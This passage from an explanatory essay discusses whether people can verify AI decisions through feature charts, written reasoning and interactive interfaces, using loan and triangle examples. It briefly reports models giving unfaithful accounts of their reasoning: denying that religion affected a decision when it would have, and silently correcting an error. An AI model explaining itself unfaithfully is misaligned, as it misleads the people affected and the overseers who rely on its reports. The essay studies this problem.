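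For this reason, questioning a language model may not help as much as the interactive tool did in the bail study, where only one of six students trusted the biased model after using the tool. That tool calculated its answers from the model's behaviour, so a question about race produced evidence about race. A language model asked to justify its own answer produces more text, which may be no more faithful than the first. For example, the applicant who was refused a loan might ask whether a different religion would have changed the decision. The answer could be no, yet the model might decide differently if she submitted the same application with a different religion. No experiment described so far has compared asking the model with changing the application, but the arithmetic example gives some reason to prefer changing the application.

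### Steps that a reader can check

Written reasoning has a large advantage over feature scores because a reader can check each step. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A model works out that the third side is 13 cm, because 25 + 144 = 169, and adds the three sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. A reader who checks every line knows that the answer is right. A chart showing that the 12 contributed more than the 5 would not help her check it. Fok and Weld would expect this kind of written explanation to improve decisions, and the failure of SHAP charts to do so is weak evidence that written reasoning would fail too.

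In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants who read ordinary written reasoning correctly judged whether it was sound 73.5% of the time and found the exact step with the error 66.1% of the time. With an interactive diagram of the same kind of reasoning, the figures were 85.6% and 85.2%. Layout therefore matters more than Gönül and colleagues' experiment on wording and length might suggest, at least when there is an error to find. The study compared only ways of presenting reasoning, so it does not show how much either improves on seeing the answer alone.

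A faulty step in a model's written reasoning does not always lead to a wrong answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models sometimes make a mistake and then correct it without saying so. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the model calculates a triangle's third side as 16 cm, then uses 13 cm in the next line and gets the right perimeter. A careful reader who rejected the answer because of the 16 would be wrong, and would have to finish the calculation herself to find out.

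Many decisions also have no steps of this kind. The applicant in the loan case could confirm his income, his debts and the ratio between them, but he could not check why the same ratio was too high in one application and acceptable in the other.
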